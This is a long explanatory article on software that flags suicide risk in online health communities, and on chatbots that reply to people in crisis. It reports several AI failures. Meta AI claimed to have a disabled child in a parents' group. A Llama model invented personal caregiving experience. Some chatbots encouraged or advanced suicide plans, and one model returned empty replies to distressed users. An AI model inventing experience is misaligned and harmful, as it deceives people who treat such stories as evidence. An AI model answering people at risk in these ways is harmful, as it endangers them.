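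The levels draw on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of plain questions. Anyone can ask them, according to Columbia University's *A Unique Suicide Risk Screening Tool*. The first question in the screening version in Research Foundation for Mental Hygiene's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (2008) is whether the person has wished to be dead or to fall asleep and not wake up. The next is whether they have had general thoughts of killing themselves. The scale also covers what the person has done to prepare, whether they have made an attempt, and when.

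Someone using the scale can ask about a plan, while a detector has only what the author chose to write. If a post doesn't mention a plan, the author may not have one or may have left it out.

Other communities define risk levels differently. *Improving Moderator Responsiveness in Online Peer Support Through Automated Triage* (Milne, McCabe and Calvo, 2019) describes a four-color scheme used on the forum of ReachOut, an Australian mental health service for young people. The scheme's top level covers a risk of harm to the post's author "or someone they know". The post about the brother could therefore count as a crisis on ReachOut, but it falls into the lowest level in *Beyond the Flag*, which grades only the risk to the post's author. A community has to settle its definitions before it can say whether a model is accurate.

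### How well do models grade severity?

Krishnan and colleagues collected 516 posts from the subreddit r/SuicideWatch in May 2026. The subreddit had more than 516,000 members in early 2025, according to *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (2025). One of the three researchers, the psychiatrist Jungjin Kim, assigned each post to a level. The team then tested how closely different tools matched Kim's ratings.

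The researchers tested OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a ready-made service that scores a message for categories such as self-harm, and chose cut-off points to convert its scores into the four levels. They also tested general language models with a prompt written by Kim, which defined each level and explained distinctions such as the difference between wishing to die and having a plan.

The first measure merges the two lower levels into "low risk" and the two upper ones into "high risk", then calculates F1 for the high-risk group. The endpoint scored 0.860, but a program that called every post high risk would score 0.79, because 335 of the 516 posts were high risk. Every post came from a forum about suicide, so the score doesn't show how well the endpoint finds suicidal posts among ordinary ones.

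The second measure, macro F1, is the average of the F1 scores for the four levels, so the rarest level counts as much as the most common. The endpoint scored only 0.395, compared with 0.24 for random guessing. It did fairly well on Attempt posts (0.71) but very badly on Ideation posts (0.18), because it chose Attempt, the most severe level, too often. It assigned that level to 69 of the 123 Behavior posts and 21 of the 54 Ideation posts.

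With Kim's prompt, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from 2025, reached a macro F1 of 0.562, the best result in the study. Larger and newer models did no better, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (0.520) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (0.505), though both companies have since released successors. When the researchers had Haiku reason step by step before answering, its score fell to 0.435. Most communities could afford to use Haiku, since grading a thousand posts would cost about a dollar.

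A moderator might still prefer the endpoint. On the simpler high-risk measure, Haiku scored 0.836, slightly below the endpoint, and Fable 5 scored 0.773, worse than calling every post high risk. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model, put only 94 of the 212 Attempt posts at the top level, even though it was told to choose the higher level when unsure. Most of its mistakes were off by one level, but a moderator may take longer to reach a farewell rated one level too low. Macro F1 gives that error no more weight than a false alarm.

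The endpoint did much worse on a second set of 405 single sentences written by a clinician, some of them harmless, such as "My shoes are tied." Its high-risk F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.93. Real posts are longer and messier, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

Kim wrote the definitions and the prompt and also rated the posts, so a model that follows the prompt has an advantage in matching the ratings. However, Kim wrote both before rating any posts, and two other psychiatrists who each rated 20 of the posts never differed from the original ratings by more than one level. That is reassuring, but 20 posts is a small sample. The study also didn't test the same models with a bare prompt, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the clinical definitions.

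All the posts were in English and came from one forum. The researchers deliberately kept more posts from levels that were scarce in their collection, so the mix doesn't show how common each level is. Two of the three authors, including Kim, have ties to Wondi AI, a company in this field. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they measured agreement with a psychiatrist's reading of the posts, and that they don't know what happened to any of the people who wrote them.

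### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a large health community gets 10,000 posts a week, 50 of them from people in imminent danger. A detector with a recall of 90 percent catches 45 of those posts and misses five. If its false-positive rate is 3 percent, it also wrongly flags about 299 of the other 9,950 posts, so only about one in eight of its 344 flags is correct.

These figures are invented, but the share of urgent posts is plausible. ReachOut's automatic system labeled between 0.4 and 1 percent of members' messages as crises.

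This table shows the effect of moving the detector's threshold, assuming that a moderator takes two minutes to read each flagged post.

| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate | Urgent posts caught | Urgent posts missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Reading time per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 10% | 49 | 1 | 995 | 1 in 21 | 35 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 3% | 45 | 5 | 299 | 1 in 8 | 11 hours |
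| High | 70% | 0.5% | 35 | 15 | 50 | 2 in 5 | 3 hours |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one finds four more people but adds about 700 false alarms. That is worthwhile if someone has time to read the flagged posts carefully. A volunteer who works an hour a day, as CommonGround's moderators did, couldn't get through even the middle threshold's queue alone. The four extra people might then be no better off, because their posts would sit unread among a thousand others.

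The same detector's flags would be correct far more often in a crisis forum. If 2,000 of the 10,000 posts were urgent, the middle setting would catch 1,800 of them and raise 240 false alarms, so nearly nine in ten flags would be correct. A colitis group therefore can't use results from r/SuicideWatch to estimate how many of its own flags will be correct.

Changing the wording of a prompt can have a similar effect to moving a threshold. In *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media*, Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 with several prompts on posts from r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers. With an "ultra-sensitive" prompt, the model found 99.98 percent of the r/SuicideWatch posts, but its F1 was only 0.71. Since the two groups were about equal in size, that score implies it also flagged about four in five of the r/teenagers posts.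 With a more balanced prompt, F1 rose to 0.85, but the model missed about 15 percent of the r/SuicideWatch posts.

Song and colleagues counted every post from r/SuicideWatch as suicidal and every post from r/teenagers as non-suicidal. By that rule, someone on r/SuicideWatch who asks how to help a friend counts as suicidal, so the model may have been right about some of the posts it appeared to miss.

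### What happens in live communities?

The tests by Krishnan and Song used posts that researchers had gathered, and no moderator was relying on the results. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, Shukla, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report on a detector in daily use at Supportiv, an American company. Supportiv runs live chats, each with a trained moderator, for small groups of people with similar troubles. It trained the detector, a small language model, on peer-support messages. The study covers about 169,000 chats from 2024.

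The detector flagged 12,602 of the 14,401 chats where moderators identified suicidal thoughts, a recall of 87.5 percent. It also flagged 14,735 chats where they did not, so 46 percent of its flags were correct. This precision is much higher than in the invented community mainly because suicidal thoughts were more common, appearing in about 8.5 percent of chats. With the same recall and false-positive rate, fewer than one flag in 20 would be correct in a community where only 50 posts in 10,000 were urgent. The comparison is rough because a chat contains many messages, so it has more chances than a single post to trigger a false alarm.

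The recall figure is probably too high. Shukla and colleagues treated the moderators' decisions as the correct answers, but the moderators could see the detector's flags. In about four-fifths of the cases, the detector flagged the chat before the moderator asked about suicide. Some moderators may have asked only because they saw a flag, and any case that both missed counts as a correct "no". All the authors are current or former Supportiv employees.

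Supportiv's moderators separated passive suicidal thoughts from immediate danger by asking people directly whether they wanted to kill themselves right now. They didn't try to grade severity from text alone. Much of a detector's value could come from prompting someone to ask that question.

ReachOut's system dates from 2016 and 2017, before modern chatbots. On a test set of 280 messages, it had an F1 of 0.84 for identifying messages that needed a moderator's attention, but only 0.60 for the urgent ones. Milne and colleagues tuned it to favor recall and let ordinary members add posts to the moderators' list. They worried that moderators who relied on the list would stop looking elsewhere, which could make a missed post less likely to get attention than before.

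High scores in other studies also need to be read with caution. *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* (García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of models that use psychological information, and rated 13 at high risk of bias and none at low risk. In one study, a model found 99 percent of the suicidal texts in a collection where about half the texts were suicidal. In another, researchers asked 142 mostly young Instagram users about current suicidal thoughts, and a simpler classifier identified only 52 percent of those who had them. The models differed, but so did the tasks, and it is easier to recognise a text already labelled suicidal than to find a suicidal person who may be posting about something else.

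### What a post can hide

People often write about death and suicide indirectly. Some use "unalive" because they expect a filter to catch the plainer word, and people who have been ill for years often joke about death. In a colitis group, "One more colonoscopy and I'm leaving this planet" will usually be taken as a joke. In a group for people with terminal cancer, "I'm ready to go" may be a calm remark about dying from the disease. A current model can probably interpret many such lines if it is told which community they come from, but a general endpoint that receives only the message lacks that context.

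Song and colleagues also tested indirect language, using 1,605 posts that hinted at suicidal thoughts without stating them. With the balanced prompt, GPT-5 found only 52 percent of these posts, while the older and smaller GPT-4o-mini found 94 percent, so a newer model isn't always a safer choice. The researchers' own system, which combined several models, scored above 99 percent. But this set had no harmless posts, so a program that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. A language model wrote the posts, and real people may hint at suicidal thoughts in other ways.

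A member's history can change what a post means. "Thank you all, you've been so kind to me" is an ordinary message from someone whose treatment has just ended, but it could be a farewell from someone who has spent a month describing despair. A moderator who knows both members might spot the difference at once, but a detector that scores one post at a time can't. Giving the software each member's earlier posts would help, though some people would share less if they knew it tracked their posts.

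A model cannot detect suicide risk from posts that members don't write. Song and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which 78 percent of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. Those patients were still talking to someone, but a forum member can stop posting altogether. Software could detect when a regular member stops posting, but most people who leave a forum have probably just recovered, got busy or lost interest.

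Evidence is thinner for languages other than English. García-Martínez and colleagues reviewed a study of a classifier applied to users of the Chinese social network Weibo who had written about suicide. It ranked a high-risk user above a lower-risk one only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

A volunteer project on Weibo shows that live monitoring in Chinese is at least possible. *A Suicide Monitoring and Crisis Intervention Strategy Based on Knowledge Graph Technology* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that used hand-built rules to grade comments from 0 to 10, mainly by how definite a suicide plan was and how soon it might be carried out. Between November 2018 and May 2020, it identified 5,766 comments at level 6 or above, the point at which volunteers stepped in. That count does not measure how many people the program missed. The rules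 graded a strong wish to die with no stated method at level 5, below the threshold for volunteers to step in.

### Should software grade risk at all?

Krishnan and colleagues argue that platforms need graded measures, partly because a California law now requires operators of companion chatbots to use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts. By contrast, NHS England's *Staying safe from suicide* (2025) tells mental health practitioners to stop sorting patients into low, medium and high risk. Most people in contact with mental health services who die by suicide had been assessed as at low or no risk, and NHS England concludes that the tools and scales used to sort patients this way "don't work".

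*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combined 53 studies published between 2015 and 2025. Most of the studies used health records. Only 6 to 17 percent of the people the algorithms rated high risk went on to harm themselves or die by suicide during the study periods. More than half of all the people who harmed themselves or died by suicide had been rated low risk.

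Deciding which post to read first is a less demanding task than predicting who will die. Someone should read "It'll be over by morning" before "I wish I wouldn't wake up", whatever happens to either writer later. The objection becomes much stronger if a community treats a low grade as a sign that someone is safe. Moods can change within hours, and the person who wrote the second post may have a plan they didn't mention. A community can reasonably use the grades to order its queue, as long as a person still reads the posts at the bottom.

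## What happens after a post is flagged as a crisis?

Suppose a member of the colitis community writes at 1:10 a.m., "Third flare this year. I've decided how I'd do it, and I don't think anyone here would notice." A detector flags the post within seconds, but several more things have to happen before she gets help, and any of them can go wrong.

| Step | What should happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
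| Visibility | The post stays up, perhaps with a dangerous detail removed | Software hides it, so members who are awake can't answer |
| First reply | Someone responds to what she wrote, asks whether she is safe and tells her how to reach help | A bot agrees that nobody would notice, or gives a helpline number for the wrong country |
| Alert | Software notifies a moderator who is on duty | The alert goes to an inbox nobody opens until eight, or to someone she is afraid of |
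| Human reading | A person reads the whole thread and judges how urgent it is | The queue is too long, or the moderator isn't sure whether to step in |
| Outside help | She contacts a helpline or, if the danger is immediate, someone calls the emergency services | Nobody knows where she lives, or police arrive when she needed a conversation |
| Follow-up | Someone checks on her the next day | The software marks the alert as resolved after the first reply |

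### What trained moderators do

Human moderators already follow a version of this chain. *Keeping Users Experiencing a Suicidal Crisis Safe Online* (Perry, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) studied a forum where a large mental health organization employs professional moderators. It analyzed 34 threads in which a member seemed close to suicide and 56 related emails between moderators and members.

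Other members usually spotted the danger first. In one thread that began with just "Seriously what's the point", an experienced member replied warmly and tagged a moderator, who posted helpline numbers.

Moderators typically replied in public and then sent a private email. One public reply, "I'm going to drop you an email to check in", showed the member that someone had read the post and showed everyone else that a moderator was dealing with it. In the email, the moderator asked whether the member had someone to talk to and whether they were worried about their immediate safety. The moderator also explained that the forum was not a crisis service, listed numbers to call and asked the member to write back. The member replied that an ex-husband had moved back in to keep watch.

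The evidence is too weak to support Perry and colleagues' conclusion that moderators don't need to do more than this. The researchers couldn't follow members who never wrote back. They also found the threads by searching moderators' emails, so the sample leaves out posts that every moderator missed.

Software could easily copy a moderator's public reply without doing the follow-up. If a bot posts "a moderator will be in touch" at 1:10 a.m. and nobody is on duty until 8 a.m., members who might have stayed up with the person who posted may go to bed.

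### How models answer people at risk

The first reply to a flagged post may come from a bot. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025) tested OLMo-2-32b, an open model from 2025, with 43 therapists and trainees. The participants played five fictional clients, each of whom disclosed seven risk factors, such as hopelessness, past self-harm or an earlier suicide attempt, one at a time and in an order that differed between clients. After each reply, the participant marked whether the model had named the risk, shown empathy, encouraged the client to seek support, given a specific resource and invited the client to say more.

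Across 829 replies, the model nearly always showed empathy and encouraged the client to seek support. It gave a specific resource in only 41 percent of replies and invited the client to keep talking in only 14 percent. These invitations became rarer as the client disclosed more. For a message about past self-harm, the estimated chance of an invitation fell from about 5 percent at the start of a conversation to 0.8 percent at the seventh message.

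Judd and colleagues describe this as withdrawal and warn that users may feel dismissed or abandoned. The model still detected the danger, since it became more likely to name the risk as the conversation went on. Every new message added a disclosure, so the test can't separate the effect of disclosures from that of a longer conversation. It also covers only one model, which is now old. In a forum, other members can keep the conversation going when a bot doesn't, as long as some are awake and think a reply is still needed.

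Some replies are harmful. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) gave five models 2,044 messages from public mental health datasets, three times each. Of these messages, 380 expressed suicidal thoughts and 139 described self-harm. GPT-4o mini then scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria written by a team that included psychologists and people with lived experience. A harmful reply might encourage suicide, describe a method, or dismiss the person's distress.

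| Model | Harmful replies to suicidal thoughts | Harmful replies to self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano (2025) | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (2025) | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (2024) | 1.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 2.2% | 4.8% |
| Grok 4 Fast (2025) | 6.4% | 17.5% |

Much of this doesn't show up in averages. Grok 4 Fast gave harmful replies to only 2.8 percent of all the messages, because about 60 percent of them didn't describe a crisis. GPT-4o mini seldom gave a harmful reply, but about 27 percent of its replies to suicidal thoughts scored in the middle of the scale. Replies with these scores typically show some care but leave out a safety step such as a crisis line.

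The automatic scores came within one point of a human rater's score 84 percent of the time, compared with 95 percent between two human raters. Small gaps between models may therefore mean little, but the gap between Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5 nano is too large to dismiss. The models saw each message alone and without an operator's instructions, so a community's own bot could do better or worse.

### Do newer models do better?

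Models available in 2026 usually recognize a crisis but often leave out part of what a response should include. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the users' messages and revised a checklist for each conversation, giving more weight to the most important items. Three language models judged each final reply against its checklist. The best model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, met 88 percent of the weighted items, and the median model met 71 percent.

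In 35 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognized the crisis, it missed at least one step for connecting the person with help. The researchers read 200 of the conversations with a missed step and found that in 94.5 percent of them, the model still offered some route to a person who could help. Together, these figures suggest that models offered no route in about 2 percent of the crises they fully recognized. In about a fifth of the longer conversations among the 200, the model had mentioned a route earlier but left it out of its last reply.

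The median model did worst on disclaimers, which may not matter much to someone in crisis, and next worst on de-escalation, where it met 46 percent of the weighted items. Models did no better when someone was acting on suicidal thoughts than when they were only considering suicide. One model returned an empty reply in 7.5 percent of conversations, which in a forum would look as if nobody had answered the post. Empty replies occurred in 34 percent of conversations with signs of growing agitation but in less than 1 percent of those about planning suicide, so a safety filter was probably reacting to the wrong signal.

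An operator may not be able to fix the omissions by listing the required steps in the bot's instructions. Models that had seen a requirement could usually tell which of two replies met it. But a model given its own account of what was missing produced a reply that met the requirement only 53 percent of the time.

Longer replies also score higher on the checklist. Muse Spark 1.2 ranked first, but Rein and colleagues found that the model with the longest replies, at a median of 747 words, fell from first to seventh after they adjusted for length. Few people in crisis will read a reply that long. Rein and colleagues also found only weak evidence that the score matches clinicians' overall view of a reply, so a community should read some replies itself before choosing a model.

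*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested longer conversations through the products' public interfaces. A language model played six people with suicidal thoughts or plans and exchanged 20 messages with each chatbot. GPT-5.4 then marked harmful behaviors, such as supporting a harmful belief or moving a plan forward. The table shows how many of the 960 conversations received at least five marks.

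| Product, tested in mid-2026 | Conversations with at least five harmful marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36% |
| Replika | 77% |
| Grok 4.3 | 83% |
| Character.AI, three characters | 85–93% |

Grok 4.3 fully recognized the danger in 85 percent of conversations but still did badly. Its failure rate rose from 65 percent when the user had suicidal thoughts to 100 percent when the user had a plan, while GPT-5.5's fell from 23 to 10 percent. A community that tests a bot only on whether it notices a crisis would miss this difference. A reassuring persona doesn't help much either, since Character.AI's "Therapist" did no better than its "Bully Cheerleader".

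The companies behind the four general models have since released newer ones. A single model also judged all the replies and may have favored those like its own. Exchanging 20 private messages with a simulated user is quite different from posting one reply in a public thread, so the results matter most to communities whose bots continue a conversation in private messages, where no other member can step in.

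### Who gets the alert?

In a private conversation with a chatbot, there may be no alert. Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, reviewed companies' practices for Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies. As of early 2026, they knew of no company that reported a user's risk of suicide to the police or connected the user directly with a person who could help. Some cases may go to a company's human reviewers, but users mostly get a crisis number or a link. OpenAI said in 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy.

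NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Nobody can know whether an alert would have prevented her death. A peer community includes other people the software could alert, which raises the question of whom it should tell.

In 2014, the British suicide-prevention charity Samaritans released Samaritans Radar, a free app that searched the tweets of accounts a subscriber followed for phrases such as "I hate myself". It emailed any matches to the subscriber, with advice on offering support. Many people hated this approach. Samaritans now acknowledges that the app neither notified the people it monitored nor asked for their consent.

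Samaritans defended the app by saying that subscribers could already see these tweets and might have missed them. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* explains why this didn't satisfy critics. Someone with few followers who tweets at three in the morning can reasonably expect hardly anyone to read it, but the app could alert followers who had missed the tweet. A former Samaritans volunteer asked, "What if your stalker was a follower?" An abuser could have used the app to learn when someone was most vulnerable. Others said they would have to censor themselves, which would have made Twitter less useful to the people Samaritans wanted to reach.

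At first, only organizations could ask Samaritans to exclude their tweets from Radar, its Twitter monitoring app. The charity later let individuals opt out too, but they had to know about the app and write in. It suspended Radar after nine days, apologized a week later and closed it permanently in March 2015. Samaritans' chief executive says in Civil Society's *Samaritans closes Twitter monitoring app permanently* that Radar "was not the right online tool".

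Nine days was too short a time to show whether Radar helped anyone or how often people misused it. The objections were mostly about consent and who received the alerts, so a more accurate model wouldn't resolve them, and it might do more harm by giving stalkers better information. Twitter already had a more careful process. According to Samaritans' launch announcement, when someone reported a user as suicidal, Twitter's staff checked the report before sending the user the charity's contact details.

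A health community can avoid Radar's main mistakes by sending alerts only to trained moderators and telling members when they join that software looks for signs of danger. It could also let members name someone to contact in an emergency. Automatically alerting a member's forum friends would repeat Radar's problem, because one of them may be a former partner.

### How soon does a person read it?

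Sending alerts to moderators can help them reply sooner. On ReachOut's forum, the triage system gave moderators a list of important messages that none of them had answered. Milne and colleagues compared moderators' behavior in the four years before the system's launch in August 2016 with the period afterward. The median wait for a moderator's reply to a crisis message fell from two hours and 23 minutes before launch to 47 minutes after it, and then to 29 minutes after ReachOut trained the moderators to use the list.

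The share of crisis messages that got a moderator's reply rose only slightly, from 80.6 to 81.6 percent. Almost one in five still got no reply from a moderator, though members or trainee moderators may have answered some of these. The list mainly helped moderators respond sooner to the kind of message they would have answered anyway, but two hours could matter a great deal to someone in danger.

It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the software. New volunteers joined around the time of the training, and the number of moderators online predicted reply times better than the triage system did. Reply times fell most before the new volunteers joined, which suggests that the list helped, but only 37 crisis messages arrived in that period. The paper is also inconsistent, since its abstract reports no significant effect on crisis reply times after accounting for forum activity,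 while its results section reports one.

Milne and colleagues used the system's labels to decide which messages were crises, so a slow reply to an urgent message that the system had marked as harmless would not count as a slow reply to a crisis. They also didn't measure whether faster replies made anyone safer.

Listing the colitis post on a moderator's screen is useless if every moderator is asleep. A community could share a night rota with other communities or pay an outside service to read alerts. If it can do neither, its automatic reply should state plainly that no moderator is likely to read the post before morning and tell the author where she can talk to someone now.

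A person who reads the alert still has to decide what to do. *Barriers and Facilitators to User Engagement and Moderation for Web-Based Peer Support* cites earlier research in which moderators were unsure when to intervene. There are options between ignoring a post and calling the police. *Detecting Recovery Problems Just in Time*, about a forum for people recovering from addiction, suggests that a moderator could offer emotional support, point to a suitable part of the recovery program or connect the person with a mentor. It also proposes letting moderators dispute a flag so that the software can learn from its mistakes.

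### When the response does harm

A helpline message takes almost no effort to post, so an operator may want to attach one to every flag. If most flags are false alarms, most of these messages will go to people who are sad or tired of being ill. They may conclude that the group wants them to take such feelings elsewhere, and regular readers may learn to skip the message. None of the studies above tested this, but Saltz and Leibowicz argue that a chatbot that shows crisis resources and then ends the conversation may be abandoning someone in a crisis. As of February 2026, this was Google's policy for Gemini when a prompt seemed very likely to involve suicide or self-harm.

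Hiding the colitis post would do more damage. Its writer already thinks nobody would notice, and hiding it would seem to prove her right. If a post describes a method, moderators can remove that detail and leave the rest up for people to answer.

A police visit is the hardest response to undo. Some helplines call the police when they think a caller is in immediate danger. People with experience of suicidal crises told Saltz and Leibowicz that such interventions can be fraught, especially for members of minority groups who face a higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being held in a psychiatric hospital against their will. These accounts come from consultations, so they can't show how often police visits do harm or save lives. Calling emergency services may still be the best choice when someone seems to be attempting suicide and can't be reached any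 other way.

For most other posts, including this one, it makes more sense to ask first. Judd and colleagues cite research showing that asking about suicide in clinical settings doesn't cause suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. Asking "Are you safe right now?" lets the poster correct a false alarm and gives a moderator more information if she is in danger. If she doesn't reply, though, she may be asleep or unable to answer.

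Overreacting can also make a community more likely to miss the next crisis. If members see a sad post lead to a police visit, some will stop posting when they feel worst, and the people who run the forum may take the drop in such posts as a sign that it is safer.

### Do people use the help they are offered?

*DistressBench* counts whether a reply mentions a crisis line, and the ReachOut study measured how quickly moderators replied. Neither recorded whether anyone then sought help. Perry and colleagues came closer because some members reported back. In the thread that began "Seriously what's the point", a moderator posted a list of helplines, and the member replied that they were in emergency, getting medical attention. The researchers treat this as acting on the moderator's advice, but the member may have gone there before reading it.

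Health care research gives some reason to doubt that a helpline number is enough. Saltz and Leibowicz cite some estimates that more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. They also cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one provider directly connects a patient with another, worked significantly better than an electronic referral. A bot's helpline message is closer to the electronic referral. A moderator could offer something more like a warm handoff by staying in touch while the member calls, but it is unclear whether a chatbot can do the same.

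Nobody seems to have measured how many people call a helpline after a bot in a peer community suggests it. Counting clicks on a helpline link would miss people who dial the number themselves and include some who click but don't go through with the call. A moderator could write to the member the next day to ask whether they managed to talk to anyone and whether it helped. The replies would give only a rough estimate, because some members won't answer and those who do may be doing better than those who don't. The message would still be worth sending, because it would show a member who thought nobody would notice that someone had.

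## Can a model give peer support without having lived the illness?

The top reply in the colitis thread came from a man who could sleep again after he finished his course of steroids. A language model could give the person asking the same information, perhaps with better evidence, but it has never taken steroids or lain awake because of them.

### What lived experience adds

The man is credible partly because he is describing something that happened to him. The seeker can ask him how long the trouble lasted, or read his older posts to see whether they match his story. She also learns from his reply that she isn't the only person this has happened to, and that the trouble can end, as it did for him.

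A model can honestly write that sleep usually improves after a course of steroids. That is better evidence about most patients than one patient's story, but it may be less convincing to someone who fears she is the exception. A model can also truthfully tell her that many people feel as she does, though it can't be one of those people.

Personal stories serve several purposes in peer communities. Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, studied 1,000 replies from two online communities for people affected by dementia, most of them family caregivers. The most common kind of story, about a quarter of the sample, helped readers navigate care systems, for instance by listing what the writer had learned to ask a care home. Others offered company in grief, described what had worked at home, or showed that the writer had been through the same thing.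 Less often, a story eased guilt, gave the reader permission to stop coping alone, or warned of a danger. One warning described a family who thought turning off the stove was enough, until the mother found another way to use it.

The researchers then told three small models to answer caregivers' posts as a peer would. Two were 2024 models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and the third was MedGemma 1.5, a newer medical model. All three were good at reassurance, but they turned stories into general advice, such as suggesting contacting a social worker without describing what happens when you do. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2 percent of the human replies and between 0.2 and 1.7 percent of the models' replies.

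Llama sometimes invented personal experience, with phrases such as "I've been there too". A subtler version was "many caregivers have shared with me", which suggests years of listening to people. Goel and colleagues recommend that a model comfort people without claiming experience, make clear where its knowledge of caregivers comes from, share real members' stories with their consent, and direct people to a human when they need someone who has lived through the same thing. They didn't ask caregivers how the replies felt to read. A newer model with clear instructions might also invent less experience.

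Models also use different vocabulary from peer specialists, who draw on their own experience to support others. In *Large Language Models in Peer-Run Community Behavioral Health Services* (2026), peer specialists noticed that models often write "patient" and "compliance" where the specialists would write "service user" and "choice". An operator could fix much of this with instructions to the model. The specialists also complained that models give confident advice people can't act on, which would be harder to fix. The specialist then has to correct advice that seems better informed than their own.

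But having an illness doesn't make someone good at supporting others. The colitis member who told a stranger to stop her steroids that night was also speaking from experience. "Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?" (2025) asked six mental health professionals to assess the work of 12 peer supporters who used an AI-assisted system. The professionals repeatedly found that the supporters had missed signs of distress or given advice too early.

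### The bot that claimed to have a child

In April 2024, a parent in a private Facebook group for New York City families asked about school programs for a "2e" ("twice exceptional") child, meaning one who is both gifted and disabled. The top-ranked comment, written by Meta AI, began "I have a child who is also 2e" and praised a particular public school. Aleksandra Korolova, who studies algorithm auditing at Princeton, shared a screenshot, and 404 Media's *Facebook's AI Told Parents Group It Has a Gifted, Disabled Child* confirmed that the post was real. The chatbot later produced an apology stating that it had no "personal experiences or children".

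The rule that let Meta AI answer any question left unanswered for an hour is a poor fit for a support group. Those questions may well be the ones few members have the experience to answer, so few members could tell if the bot's answer was invented.

Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado Boulder, explains in Discover Magazine why a model would write as if it had a child. Parents in a group often begin their answer to another parent's question by mentioning their own child, so a model trained on such posts is likely to do the same.

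Fiesler argues that people ask a group rather than a search engine because they want an answer from someone who has lived through the problem, or a human reaction such as sympathy. Fiesler has type 1 diabetes and follows Facebook groups where parents of newly diagnosed children ask for help. Members answer from experience and add things like "We've all been there." Fiesler writes that a bot claiming to have cared for a diabetic child would be "borderline cruel", and that many contexts, such as online support communities, are best left to humans.

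The case against letting bots invent experiences is very strong. Inventing them is cruel, and it also misleads people in health communities, who treat each other's stories as evidence. If a bot writes "I stopped my tablets and I've been fine", readers may weigh up the case of a patient who doesn't exist. Fiesler's broader conclusion is harder to establish, because a bot that identifies itself as a bot and claims no personal experience deceives nobody. Experiments are needed to find out whether such a bot can still comfort people.

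### Koko's experiment

Koko is a free service where people ask other users for emotional support. For a few days in October 2022, it let the people writing replies request a draft from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and then edit, send or reject the draft. About 4,000 people received support this way, through some 30,000 messages.

In January 2023, Koko's co-founder, Rob Morris, wrote on Twitter that users had rated the AI-assisted messages "significantly higher" than those people wrote alone, and that response times had halved, to well under a minute. But Koko had withdrawn the feature. Morris wrote that once people learned a machine had helped to create the messages, "it didn't work", and that "Simulated empathy feels weird, empty".

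Many readers took this to mean that Koko had experimented on vulnerable people and told them afterwards. Popular Science's *Popular youth mental health service faces backlash after experimenting with AI-chatbot advice*, citing New Scientist, reported that users did not seem to have been alerted up front. Morris disputed this in Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*, saying that Koko explained the feature when people signed up and that every assisted message carried a notice that it was "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Koko (2023) also stated that recipients saw the notice every time. Morris said the "people" who found the messages empty were himself and the Koko team.

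Some of this disagreement may be about timing. Someone in distress who sees the notice when she opens a reply knows what she is reading, but she had no chance to refuse it beforehand. Morris called the feature "opt-in", which clearly fits the person who asked for a draft but less clearly fits the person who received the resulting reply.

Koko did not get approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people before it starts. It did not need approval because it was a private company working outside a formal medical setting. John Torous, a psychiatrist at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, told Gizmodo that anyone going beyond standard care should "overly disclose" what they are doing, especially with people seeking emergency or peer support. Koko later said its clinical advisers would discuss guidelines on review board approval.

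If only Koko's own team found the messages empty, as Morris's clarification suggests, the experiment doesn't support its best-known finding, that recipients felt let down when they learned AI had helped. If all the recipients saw the notice, they also gave the higher ratings knowing about the AI. But Koko gave no figures in its statement, and it doesn't appear to have published a controlled study. The people replying chose when to send an AI draft, so they may have used drafts for posts that were easier to answer.

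### What changes when people know?

Models can write text that comforts people. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), participants read replies about verbal harassment and felt more heard after a model's reply than after an expert's. The difference was 0.82 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen rating of a model's reply would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an expert's about 72 percent of the time.

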